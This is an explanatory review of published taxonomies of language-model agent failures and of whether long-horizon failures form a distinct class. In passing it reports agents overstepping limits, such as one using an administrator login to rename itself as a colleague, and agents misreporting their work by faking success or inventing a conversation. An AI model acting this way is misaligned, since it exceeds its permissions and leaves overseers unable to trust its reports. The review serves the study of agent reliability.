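# Taxonomies of language-model agent failures and whether they treat long-horizon failures as distinct

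## What a failure taxonomy is, and what it would mean for long-horizon failures to be distinct

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and reading their results. Agents often fail, and researchers have published a growing number of failure taxonomies, which are sets of named failure categories with definitions. Most come from people or models reading records of agent runs and labelling what went wrong. The taxonomies differ on whether failures in long tasks are a distinct class or ordinary errors that had more time to do damage.

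*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

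Annotators might label this failure differently. One might pick the renaming, which fell outside the task, another the message to the wrong person, and a third the long wait without a check. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a similar simulated company, mentions an agent that renamed another user as a shortcut and lists it under "Deceiving oneself". That label describes the agent's state of mind, while "action outside the task" or "repeated waiting" would describe its behaviour.

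A trace, called a trajectory in some papers, is the full record of the messages, reasoning, actions and results in one agent run. A step is one cycle within a trace, in which the model reasons, takes an action and observes the result.

### How researchers build a scheme

The traces collected for a taxonomy limit which categories can emerge. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 traces. These averaged 28 steps in software engineering, 33 in computer use and 10 in scientific data analysis, and the longest had 200. So even a study of long-horizon agents consists mostly of runs of a few dozen steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues dropped seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because neither humans nor models read traces that long in one pass. This is sensible for label quality, but it removes the runs in which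 a failure specific to long runs would be most likely to appear.

Annotators then label the traces in one of two ways. In grounded theory, a method from qualitative research, they start without categories. They describe freely what went wrong in each trace (open coding), compare each new description with earlier ones, group related ones, and stop when further traces yield nothing new. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the MAST scheme this way in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

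The alternative is a codebook, a list of categories that researchers fix before labelling begins. Rahman and colleagues drafted one with 88 categories from a first reading of failed traces and from earlier literature, including failures they expected but had not yet seen. Ten of the 88 never appeared. Fixing categories in advance helps researchers avoid fitting them to one corpus, but it can miss failures nobody anticipated. Rahman and colleagues therefore used open coding for mistakes that fitted no category, and found an unforeseen cluster in which agents faked success.

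Some studies combine the two. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three annotators described each of 200 failed traces in their own words before they saw the scheme. Mapping those descriptions onto the categories then measured how much the scheme covered. This check is particularly useful for long-run failures, since a gap in the scheme would produce descriptions that fit none of its categories.

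The first draft of a failure taxonomy usually changes once a second person applies it. Annotators label the same traces separately, find where they disagree, and then rewrite definitions, split a category that covers two things, merge two they cannot tell apart, or drop one. Merging can hide long-horizon failures, because annotators trying to agree will tend to put a rare long-run failure in the same category as a common short-run one if the two look much alike in the traces.

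### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches they would produce by chance. Suppose annotators A and B read 100 failed traces and mark each as either "gave up the goal" or "other error" (the figures are invented):

| | B: gave up the goal | B: other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gave up the goal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
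| A: other error | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 traces, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each annotator uses "gave up the goal" for 20% of the traces. If both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would coincide on that label 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and on "other error" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.68, and

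$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often, the same 80 matches would have given a $p_e$ of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.60. A rare label therefore gets a lower kappa than a common one at the same raw agreement, and long-run failures will be rare in any corpus made up mainly of short runs.

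Cemri and colleagues follow a convention that treats kappa values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.9 as almost perfect. Published figures vary widely, largely depending on what the annotators have to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 cases into seven categories and agreed on 29, a kappa of 0.957, which the paper attributes to defining categories by concrete, observable behaviour. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports uneven agreement. It is easy to judge whether a code file contradicts the agent's report, but failures that require judging the agent's metacognition are harder, and the paper treats its findings on them as less certain. A label such as "gave up the goal" is probably also hard to judge, because it depends on what the agent was still trying to do.

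Another limit of kappa is that it measures only whether two readers apply the definitions alike. Even after refinement, both may agree on the wrong cause.

People cannot read thousands of traces closely, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels each trace using the category definitions. Rahman and colleagues had human annotators locate the first mistake in each run and used a judge to assign mistakes to categories. Agreement between two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the ten broad families of failure but only 0.30 for the individual categories, and they drew no conclusions from single categories. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agreement between two models labelling failure modes ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task. Counts for a long-run category may therefore be unreliable even when the codebook defines it precisely.

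Agreement between a person and a model is also different from agreement between two people. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports human–LLM kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for its two bodies of material, but calls them auxiliary evidence. Its independent check is a second human annotator, who saw neither the earlier labels nor the model's output. Wang, Wen and colleagues relied more on the model. They had it label every trace and used human labels from an existing dataset only for comparison afterwards.

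### Measuring the length of a run

Researchers measure length in at least four ways, and the same run can be long on one measure and short on another.

The number of steps taken is the easiest measure of length to extract from a trace, but failure itself can lengthen or shorten a run. In *TheAgentCompany*, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 steps per task and completed 11% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 and completed 30%. Some of the weaker model's extra steps were loops and aimless exploration. GPT-4o averaged under 15, apparently because it tended to give up early. If a study sorts failed runs by steps taken and finds more repetition in the long ones, the finding is partly circular, because repetition adds steps.

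A task's horizon can be measured by the number of steps a perfect agent would need, which depends on the task and not on the agent attempting it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in its benchmark, HORIZON, so an agent that fails a simple task after 50 actions has still failed a short task. The drawback is that somebody has to know the best solution, which is feasible for buying headphones on a website but hardly feasible for running a profitable shop.

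**Human working time.** Another measure is how long a person would need to complete the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this measures how demanding a task is, not how many of its steps depend on each other.

One measure of a task's horizon is how long the agent runs continuously. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine by placing orders, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but most runs consumed around 25 million tokens (word fragments a model processes) and took five to ten hours of real time. One model lasted 222 simulated days. Outside simulations, running time is often given in calendar days, which can mislead. AI Digest, which runs a shared environment called the AI Village, counts 11 days that its agents spent on a puzzle game as 44 agent hours, because the agents ran for only part of each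 day.

A mistake's position in a run is also separate from the length of the task. Rahman and colleagues record whether a mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of its run. In a 30-step run, a mistake at step 21 already falls in the last third, so finding that early and late mistakes differ does not establish that short and long tasks fail differently.

"Long-horizon" usually describes tasks that need many dependent steps, where a later step can succeed only if earlier results were right and the agent can still access them.

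### Three senses of "distinct"

Someone who calls long-horizon failures distinct may be claiming any of the following:

- **Distinct in category:** the scheme has a category for them.
- **Distinct in mix:** the proportions of different failures change as tasks lengthen.
- **Distinct in cause:** long runs have a cause of failure that short runs lack.

A taxonomy can include a category for long-horizon failures even when those failures have no distinct cause. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks and about 13% of 200-step tasks. A researcher reading the failures might reasonably create a category called "long-run collapse", and most of the traces in it would be long, even though a mistake made at step 180 could equally have happened at step 3.

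The cause can also be there without the category. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and in *Vending-Bench* the agent received just the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Imagine an agent whose user says early on that it must never touch a certain folder. Hundreds of steps later that message has dropped out of the window, and the agent deletes the folder. An annotator with a general-purpose scheme would probably choose "disobeyed instructions", the same label as for an agent that ignored an instruction still in its window. Only the long run had this cause, and the label hides it. (Whether full windows explain the breakdowns that researchers have actually seen is another question; Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the two.)

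The mix of failures can change with task length even when the rate of each kind stays the same, so a changing mix does not by itself show that long-horizon failures are distinct. Suppose an agent issues a bad command on 1% of its steps and wrongly declares the task finished in 10% of its runs. On ten-step tasks, it averages 0.1 of each mistake per run. On 200-step tasks, it averages two bad commands and 0.1 false finishes per run, so bad commands rise from half of its mistakes to 95%.

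Distinctness in cause is the strongest claim, and labelled traces alone can hardly establish it, because they give counts, not comparisons in which only length varies. Published claims of distinctness often don't specify which sense is meant. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who built a continuously running simulation called Emergence World, argue that dynamics such as behavioural drift emerge only over time, which can mean weeks to months. If so, short tests will miss the drift, but it could still be an accumulation of small errors that also occur in short runs.

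### Three failures reported from long runs

Goal abandonment is one of the three main candidates for a class of long-run failures. An agent abandons its assigned goal when it stops pursuing it even though the goal is unmet and still attainable. For example, one *Vending-Bench* agent mistook the arrival date of an order, declared its business closed and refused to continue. Goal abandonment differs from goal drift, the gradual movement away from an assigned goal, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) set out to measure.

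Identity drift is when an agent stops acting as, or describing itself as, the role or entity it was set up to be. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a month-long trial in which a Claude model ran a small office shop, the agent announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Narrative invention is when an agent produces a false account of its actions, results or situation and then acts on it or reports it as fact. The same agent cited a conversation about restocking with an employee who did not exist. *Let It Go* calls a related failure, "narrative lock-in", a distinct failure mode of open-ended, long-horizon agents.

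The reports come mainly from runs that were both long and loosely specified. The shopkeeper's task was to generate profits, with no fixed end point and customers who enjoyed provoking it. In the AI Village, agents work for one to three weeks at a time on goals such as reducing global poverty, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. By contrast, the coding and terminal tasks behind Rahman and colleagues' codebook have outcomes that a test can check. Because longer runs also tend to be more loosely specified, a case report from a month-long shop cannot separate the effects of the two. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the blazer episode, and noted that parts of the set-up had misled the agent, which had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

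## General-purpose schemes built from annotated traces

Later studies use two schemes from 2025, MAST and TRAIL, as reference points. Researchers built both from traces of benchmark tasks and did not set out to study long runs in particular, so any category for long-run failures would have had to come from the traces.

### MAST

MAST covers multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles exchange messages to complete one task. Cemri and colleagues took traces from seven open-source frameworks, the software packages that define the roles and pass the messages. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents acting as programmer, reviewer or tester. HyperAgent divides bug fixing between a planner and three helpers. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one mock app, such as email or a music player. The AG2 runs are mostly maths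 conversations, while Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. The researchers excluded the commercial agent Manus because they could not get full traces of its runs.

Figures for MAST differ between editions of the paper. The April 2025 preprint drew on more than 200 traces and called the first of its three categories "specification issues". The edition that Cemri and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, has 1,642 traces and calls that category "system design issues". Both editions list the same 14 failure modes, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers did not search the extra traces for new kinds of failure. A model labelled most of them using the existing 14 modes, so it could not add new ones.

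The categories came from a much smaller grounded-theory analysis. According to the NeurIPS edition, six experts read about 150 programming and maths traces from five of the frameworks (all but Magentic-One and OpenManus). The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them.

Three annotators then refined the draft in three rounds, each on five randomly chosen traces. The April preprint reports kappa values of 0.24, 0.92 and 0.84 for the three rounds, so agreement was weak at first and became strong after the annotators reworked the definitions together. The NeurIPS edition reports only an average of 0.88 for the final rounds, which matches the mean of the last two.

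The later figures each rest on only 70 yes-or-no judgements per annotator (five traces times 14 modes). A failure that occurs in 5% of traces has only about a 54% chance of appearing in any of the 15 traces used across the three rounds, so these rounds provide little evidence about agreement on rare modes. The traces also came from the pool the experts had used to build the scheme. Traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One provided a harder test because neither system had been used to build it. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on those traces without changing any definition.

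Humans labelled failure modes in 210 of the 1,642 traces, and OpenAI's o1 model alone labelled the other 1,432. Adding worked examples to o1's prompt raised its agreement with the experts from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77.

The shares below come from the NeurIPS edition.

| Mode | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | An agent breaks the constraints or requirements of the task | 11.8% |
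| Disobey role specification | An agent ignores the duties and limits of its role and may behave like another agent | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | The context shrinks unexpectedly, and the agent disregards recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when their interaction should end and may carry on needlessly | 12.4% |
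| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.4%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose context and progress | 2.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent does not request more information when the data are unclear or incomplete | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Agents deviate from the objective or focus of the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not share information that could affect other agents' decisions | 0.85% |
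| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards or gives too little weight to what another agent contributes | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | Agents end a dialogue or task before they have exchanged all necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents omit some or all checks of their results | 8.2% |
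| Incorrect verification | Agents check information or decisions inadequately | 9.1% |

In one of these failures, ChatDev was asked for a Wordle game with a new word every day but wrote a program with a fixed word list, and it did so again after the prompt had ruled that out. In AppWorld, an agent in charge of the phone app never told its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor never asked, and the logins kept failing. An AG2 assistant correctly pointed out that a maths problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but the other agent kept telling it to continue.

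One run can carry several labels, and the shares add up to 100% apart from rounding, so they describe the mix of labels rather than the percentage of runs with each failure. In the released dataset, *MAD*, each record holds a full trace with a yes or no for every mode. An agent that repeats a step twice therefore counts the same as one that repeats it two hundred times, and a yes does not show whether the failure came early or late. A researcher would have to go back to the traces to find out how the mix changes as runs get longer.

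The mix of failures also depends heavily on which systems produced the runs. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in task verification. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, while AppWorld often stopped too early. Since ChatDev and MetaGPT together produced 46% of the traces, the overall shares partly reflect how those two frameworks organise tasks.

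None of the 14 definitions mentions the length of a run. Although Cemri and colleagues describe inter-agent misalignment as including "gradual derailment from the initial task", the corresponding mode, task derailment, requires only a deviation from the objective. It therefore covers a sudden deviation as well as one that develops over several weeks. An earlier edition illustrates the mode with a maths conversation about a man who buys goats and cows at a market. The agents correctly worked out that he had spent $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left, which nobody had asked, and gave $5,500 as the answer.

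Among MAST's failure modes, loss of conversation history comes closest to being specific to long runs, because a longer run has more history to lose. But its definition covers any unexpected truncation of that history, even in a short run. MAST also assigns each mode to one or more stages (before, during or after execution), but these describe the order of the work, and even a two-minute run goes through all of them.

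Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that better system design could reduce, so MAST has no mode for made-up facts or results. They acknowledged that some failures, such as hallucination, come from limits of the models themselves, and they did not claim that the scheme was exhaustive.

### TRAIL

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) at Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, considered MAST too narrow because it dealt only with reasoning and coordination. Their scheme, presented in *TRAIL*, also includes hallucination and technical breakdowns, such as a failed call to an outside service.

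They also labelled traces in finer detail. Their traces are structured logs divided into spans, and each span records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators attached every error to a span and gave it a category, a description, supporting evidence and an impact rating. They found 841 errors in 148 traces, or 5.7 per trace.

Most of the traces come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and reading files. A manager agent and a search agent, both running on OpenAI's o3-mini, worked on these together. The rest come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of reported bugs in real software projects, which a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix.

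To make errors more likely in the coding runs, Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of outputs and forced the agent to explore. The prompt also included an instruction not to give up and a promise of $1,000,000 for a correct solution, so these runs are poorly suited to studying agents that abandon their goals.

TRAIL has three branches. Reasoning errors range from hallucination and misread tool output to choosing the wrong tool or producing malformed output. System execution errors include missing permissions, rate limits and timeouts. Planning and coordination errors concern the agent's handling of context, tools, goals and subtasks. The categories that matter most for long runs come from the first and last of these groups:

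| Category | Branch | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Language-only hallucination | Reasoning | The agent makes a fabricated or ungrounded statement that conflicts with real-world knowledge |
| Tool-related hallucination | Reasoning | The agent invents a tool's output or capabilities |
| Instruction Non-compliance | Reasoning | The agent fails to perform the task and does something else instead |
| Context Handling Failures | Planning and coordination | The agent overflows its context window, loses track of its state or forgets important context |
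| Resource Abuse | Planning and coordination | The agent calls a tool excessively because of memory problems |
| Goal Deviation | Planning and coordination | The system deviates from the task or a subtask |

An agent that does something other than its task fits both Goal Deviation and Instruction Non-compliance, and the definitions do not help an annotator choose between them. The labels are in different branches, so the choice determines whether the failure counts as faulty reasoning or faulty planning. If annotators put some of these failures under Instruction Non-compliance, which together with Formatting Errors accounts for 353 of the 841 errors, Goal Deviation will look rarer than it is.

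Context Handling Failures also overlaps with other categories. In one published example, the agent printed a variable's entire contents although its instructions forbade printing more than 500 characters. The annotator chose Context Handling Failures, presumably because that much text can fill the context window, but the agent had also clearly broken its instructions. The category is awkward for studying long runs because it combines window overflow, which takes a lot of text, with forgetting, which can happen after a few steps.

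TRAIL instructs LLM judges to mark the first instance of an error, except for Resource Abuse, where they mark the last. If a researcher used these positions to find out which failures come late in a run, Resource Abuse would appear late partly because of this rule.

Some errors have no obvious single location. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a GAIA run in which an agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and made them up. TRAIL's annotators had marked four errors in the run. Checks on individual spans caught the formatting error and the hallucination but missed the poor retrieval and the excessive tool calls, which became visible only when a judge considered the whole run. Gradual drift would probably be hard to locate for the same reason, since each step may look acceptable on its own.

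Models are bad at judging a whole run at once when the trace is long. Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 entire TRAIL traces and asked it to find the errors. Only 29% of the error locations it reported on GAIA traces matched a span that annotators had marked, and only 7% did on the longer SWE-bench traces. The same model reached 82% and 86% inside their system, which assesses spans separately and adds checks on the whole run. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and the comparison favours their product, but the gap is large.

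In TRAIL's original tests, the errors most relevant to long runs appeared to be among the hardest for models to spot. Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models and scored each category with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On Context Handling Failures, nearly all the models scored 0, and the best scored 0.18. On Goal Deviation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70, but o1 scored 0.05 or less.

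This is a concern for MAST, because o1 labelled most of its corpus. The two tests differ, however, because in MAST o1 had worked examples and only had to decide whether each mode was present. Its overall agreement with experts was good, but that can hide poor performance on individual modes. For instance, the small share for lost conversation history could partly reflect o1 missing it.

TRAIL's human labels were checked less rigorously than MAST's. Reviewers went over 63 traces and changed the labels on 5.6% of spans in the coding runs and 5.3% in the GAIA runs, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. This is weaker evidence than a kappa from independent labelling, because the reviewers were revising existing labels. Most spans also contain no error, which keeps the percentage of changed labels low.

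### Categories induced from each system's own traces

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), who include some of the team behind MAST, argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that no fixed list of failures can be enough. They present AdaMAST, a procedure in which language models write a new scheme for each agent system from that system's traces. Every scheme has the same three broad headings: failures of the system as a whole, failures of particular roles, and failures specific to the subject matter. The categories under these headings are written separately for each system. For a competitive-programming agent, one category might be choosing a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at every step) where the problem requires dynamic programming.

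AdaMAST builds its scheme without people writing categories or labelling traces. It first extracts the subject matter, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour from the traces. It then proposes categories under each heading, removes duplicates and drops any category that lacks evidence in the traces. Four LLM annotators test the draft on held-out traces, using five traces per round for up to five rounds. AdaMAST accepts the scheme once the annotators' average kappa reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and the categories cover enough of the errors found. Otherwise, it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again.

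Since agreement alone does not make the categories correct, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues also compared them with TRAIL's expert labels. The same panel of annotators, with the same prompts, matched the experts at a kappa of 0.682 when using AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 when using TRAIL's own. The comparison covers broad areas of failure, not individual categories. Even so, it is surprising that the annotators matched the experts better with new categories than with the ones the experts had used. Perhaps TRAIL's categories are hard to apply from their definitions alone, which would fit the overlaps described above. The result does not show that AdaMAST finds failures the experts missed, because the comparison treats the experts' labels as correct.

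The main evidence against fixed lists is the low overlap between schemes induced for different domains. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues induced schemes for six domains and, for each pair, divided the number of shared categories by the number that appeared in either scheme. The average was 0.14. At that rate, two schemes of 20 categories each would share about five. They argue that if a fixed checklist were sufficient, the procedure would keep producing the same categories.

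This is partly by design, though, because two of the three headings are for categories tied to particular roles or subjects, which will differ between a maths solver and a coding agent. Fixed lists also remain useful in practice. In one test, a coding agent that reviewed its own work during a run solved 60% of tasks with free-text reflection, 68% with MAST's categories and 70% with AdaMAST's.

For long runs, AdaMAST has an obvious attraction: given traces from a month-long shop, it could name failures that no benchmark had produced. Rare ones might still slip through. If annotators tested a scheme on 25 randomly chosen traces, the most that five rounds allow, a failure that occurs in 1% of traces would have only a 22% chance of appearing. (AdaMAST picks its test traces to represent different groups of runs, which may help.)

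A bigger difficulty is that researchers need to apply the same categories to short and long runs to find out whether the mix of failures changes with length. Schemes induced separately from each would use different terms, and it would be hard to tell how much of that difference reflected the agents' behaviour. AdaMAST can also revise a scheme while the system is in use, so counts from different months may not be comparable either. A sensible compromise would be to induce one scheme from both short and long runs and then keep it fixed.

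### What the traces could contain

The traces behind MAST and TRAIL differ a good deal in size and format, but all come from tasks with a definite end.

| Corpus | Tasks | Models running the agents | Traces | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, NeurIPS edition | Writing small programs, maths, multiple-choice questions, web research, bug fixing, operating mock apps | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama | 1,642 | Over 15,000 lines on average for the 150 or so used to build the scheme |
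| TRAIL, GAIA part | Questions that require web research and reading files | o3-mini | 118 | 8.3 spans and about 287,000 tokens on average |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench part | Fixing bugs in real software projects | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 32.6 spans and about 617,000 tokens on average |

TRAIL's figures for its two parts add up to 149 traces, one more than the total in its abstract. The runs are short when measured in operations, but they look longer in TRAIL's token counts, which describe raw logs. A GAIA trace with eight spans averages about 35,000 tokens per span, probably because the log stores the full prompt each time an agent calls a model.

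MAST's corpus leans even more towards small tasks. Almost half of the traces (790) come from ProgramDev, a set of programming exercises such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku, or from its larger successor. Cemri and colleagues chose relatively straightforward problems for ProgramDev to make failures easier to isolate. Another 36% are AG2 conversations about maths or multiple-choice questions. Web research, bug fixing and mock apps make up the remaining 16%.

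A scheme built from traces can include only the failures that appear in them. MAST's annotators stopped when new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. This gave them good reason to think that more programming and maths runs wouldn't either, but no evidence about agents that run a shop for a month. A failure that occurs once in every thousand benchmark runs has about a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 150. A larger sample would raise that chance, but more short runs wouldn't reveal a failure that arises only after days of continuous operation.

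The agents' instructions and organisation narrow the range further. ChatDev moves through fixed phases of design, coding and testing, with two agents working together on each subtask. Its agents have little opportunity to stray from the task for long, and none has to maintain a role for weeks. The models are also dated. The newest one running agents in either corpus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025.

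MAST and TRAIL have no category for long-run failures, but this is weak evidence that such failures are not distinct. Their existing categories are stronger evidence that agents can repeat steps, lose earlier context and stray from the task without a long run, since agents did all three while writing small games and solving word problems. Researchers who consider one of these behaviours specific to long runs would have to show that it has a different cause there, or that it becomes more frequent per step as the run goes on.

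## Schemes that give task length a place of its own

Some schemes include task length in their definitions, unlike MAST and TRAIL. HORIZON, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, labels three of its seven failure categories as specific to long tasks. A 2026 synthesis of 27 papers has a separate cluster for long tasks. General evaluation frameworks mostly treat length as a budget of steps or memory that an agent can use up.

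### How HORIZON measures and extends a task

HORIZON measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon (H*), the number of steps a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an H* of 8. Compositional depth (s) counts the decision points on the task's most complicated path. A plain sequence of steps has a depth of 1, whereas "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3.

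Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip, such as permission checks before a change to a file. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one. The resulting horizons are

$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s), \qquad H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s),$$

where Δ(s) is the number of inserted steps and ε(s) is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking that one has not upset another. To take invented figures, a shell task that needs four commands and gains two permission checks at each of two extensions ends up with an H* of 8. Three web tasks of 5, 4 and 6 actions, plus 2 for moving between them, have an H* of 17.

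Only depth extension reliably produces a long-horizon task in the usual sense of many dependent steps. In one of the extended web tasks, the agent has to find out what customers say about a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. It can get the last answer right after getting the first one wrong. Wang and colleagues consider breadth extension better suited to web and robot tasks, and depth extension to operating-system (OS) and database tasks, so differences between domains could partly reflect how the tasks were lengthened. They also use s for both decision depth and extension level, although three unrelated questions in a row have a decision depth of 1 and an extension level of 3.

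GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were tested on more than 700 tasks involving websites, shell commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success rates fell steeply in every domain as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at the longer levels, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These declines alone don't show that agents fail for new reasons on longer tasks.

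### Seven categories and their tags

To build HORIZON's categories, Wang and colleagues started with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product or process can go wrong. They then collected failures from earlier papers on agents, rather than starting from traces as MAST did, and grouped them until seven categories remained.

| Category | Tag | What goes wrong | Example |
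|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any length | The environment changes or misbehaves, or the agent misreads its state | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Any length | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | The user wants permissions changed on all files except their own, and the agent changes every file |
| False assumption | Any length | The agent treats a guess as fact | The agent assumes that every database table records a creation date |
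| Planning error | Any length | The agent divides the task into wrong or badly ordered steps, or picks a wrong action | The agent deletes the backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Mainly long | The agent ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its context | The user puts the payments tables off limits, and the agent later proposes deleting an index on them |
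| History error accumulation | Mainly long | An early mistake persists and distorts later steps | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Mainly long | Information the agent needs no longer fits in its context | Notices about who owns which files disappear when older messages drop out |

The "mainly long" tag means that a category is rare in short tasks. It does not show which categories are most sensitive to length, because Wang and colleagues say the other four often get worse with length too. They publish no counts from short tasks to support the tag, and MAST's results give some reason to doubt it. History error accumulation includes repeating an action that has already failed. A similar failure, step repetition, was MAST's most common mode in a corpus made up largely of small programming and maths tasks.

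Forgetting is when the agent fails to act on an instruction that is still in its context, whereas memory limitation is when the instruction has dropped out because the history outgrew the context window or a summary omitted it. A larger window could keep an instruction from dropping out, but it would not help with one that the agent already has and ignores.

The paper's longer definition of forgetting blurs this distinction by listing limited context windows among the causes. An annotator could label a dropped instruction as forgetting under that definition, but the examples would put it under memory limitation. The name "catastrophic forgetting" is also misleading, because in machine learning it usually means that a network loses earlier skills when it trains on new ones, and HORIZON's agents do no training.

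Some failures would fit a long-task category and an any-length category equally well. The examples of environment failures and of history error accumulation include practically the same case, in which an agent doesn't notice that a command failed and issues further commands that depend on it.

For its worked examples, the paper resolves such overlaps by checking for failures in a fixed order: an environment problem, then a broken constraint, then invented information. It considers forgetting, planning, history or memory only if none of these applies. An agent that deletes an index on the payments tables has broken an explicit constraint, so the failure is classified as misunderstood instructions without a check for forgetting. If the LLM judge worked in the same order, its counts would understate the long-task categories.

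Two experts labelled 40 failed traces and reached a kappa of 0.61. The judge model agreed with one of them more closely than the other expert did, with a kappa of 0.84. This is odd, and one possible reason is that the researchers had calibrated the judge to that expert's reading of the categories. Forty traces are also too few to test the rare categories. At the rates the judge later found, a random sample of 40 would contain about five memory limitations, about one case of either forgetting or false assumption, and almost certainly no history error accumulation.

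### Whether HORIZON's mix of failures shifts with length

Wang and colleagues claim that as the horizon grows, success drops and the mix of failures shifts structurally, with planning errors and memory-related failures becoming dominant. Long-horizon failures would then be distinct in their mix, but testing this requires each category's share of failures at each extension level. The main text gives the shares by domain, and the appendices give them by domain, by model and by both together, but neither gives them by length. The claim could still be true, and the researchers could probably check it with their existing data, since every task has a known extension level.

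| Domain | Traces | Failures | Largest categories among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 582 | Planning error 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| OS | 2,146 | 1,282 | Planning error 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 84 | 53 | Planning error 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 78 | Planning error 94.9% |

Planning errors, which are tagged as any-length, are the largest category in every domain. The three long-task categories together account for at most 21% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 7% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Most of GPT-5-mini's share is memory limitation (18.3%), which makes up only 2.2% of Claude's failures. Forgetting accounts for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, even with false assumptions included, although it is described as a dominant bottleneck in the paper's conclusion. History error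 accumulation accounts for a single trace across all domains, or 0.1% of OS failures.

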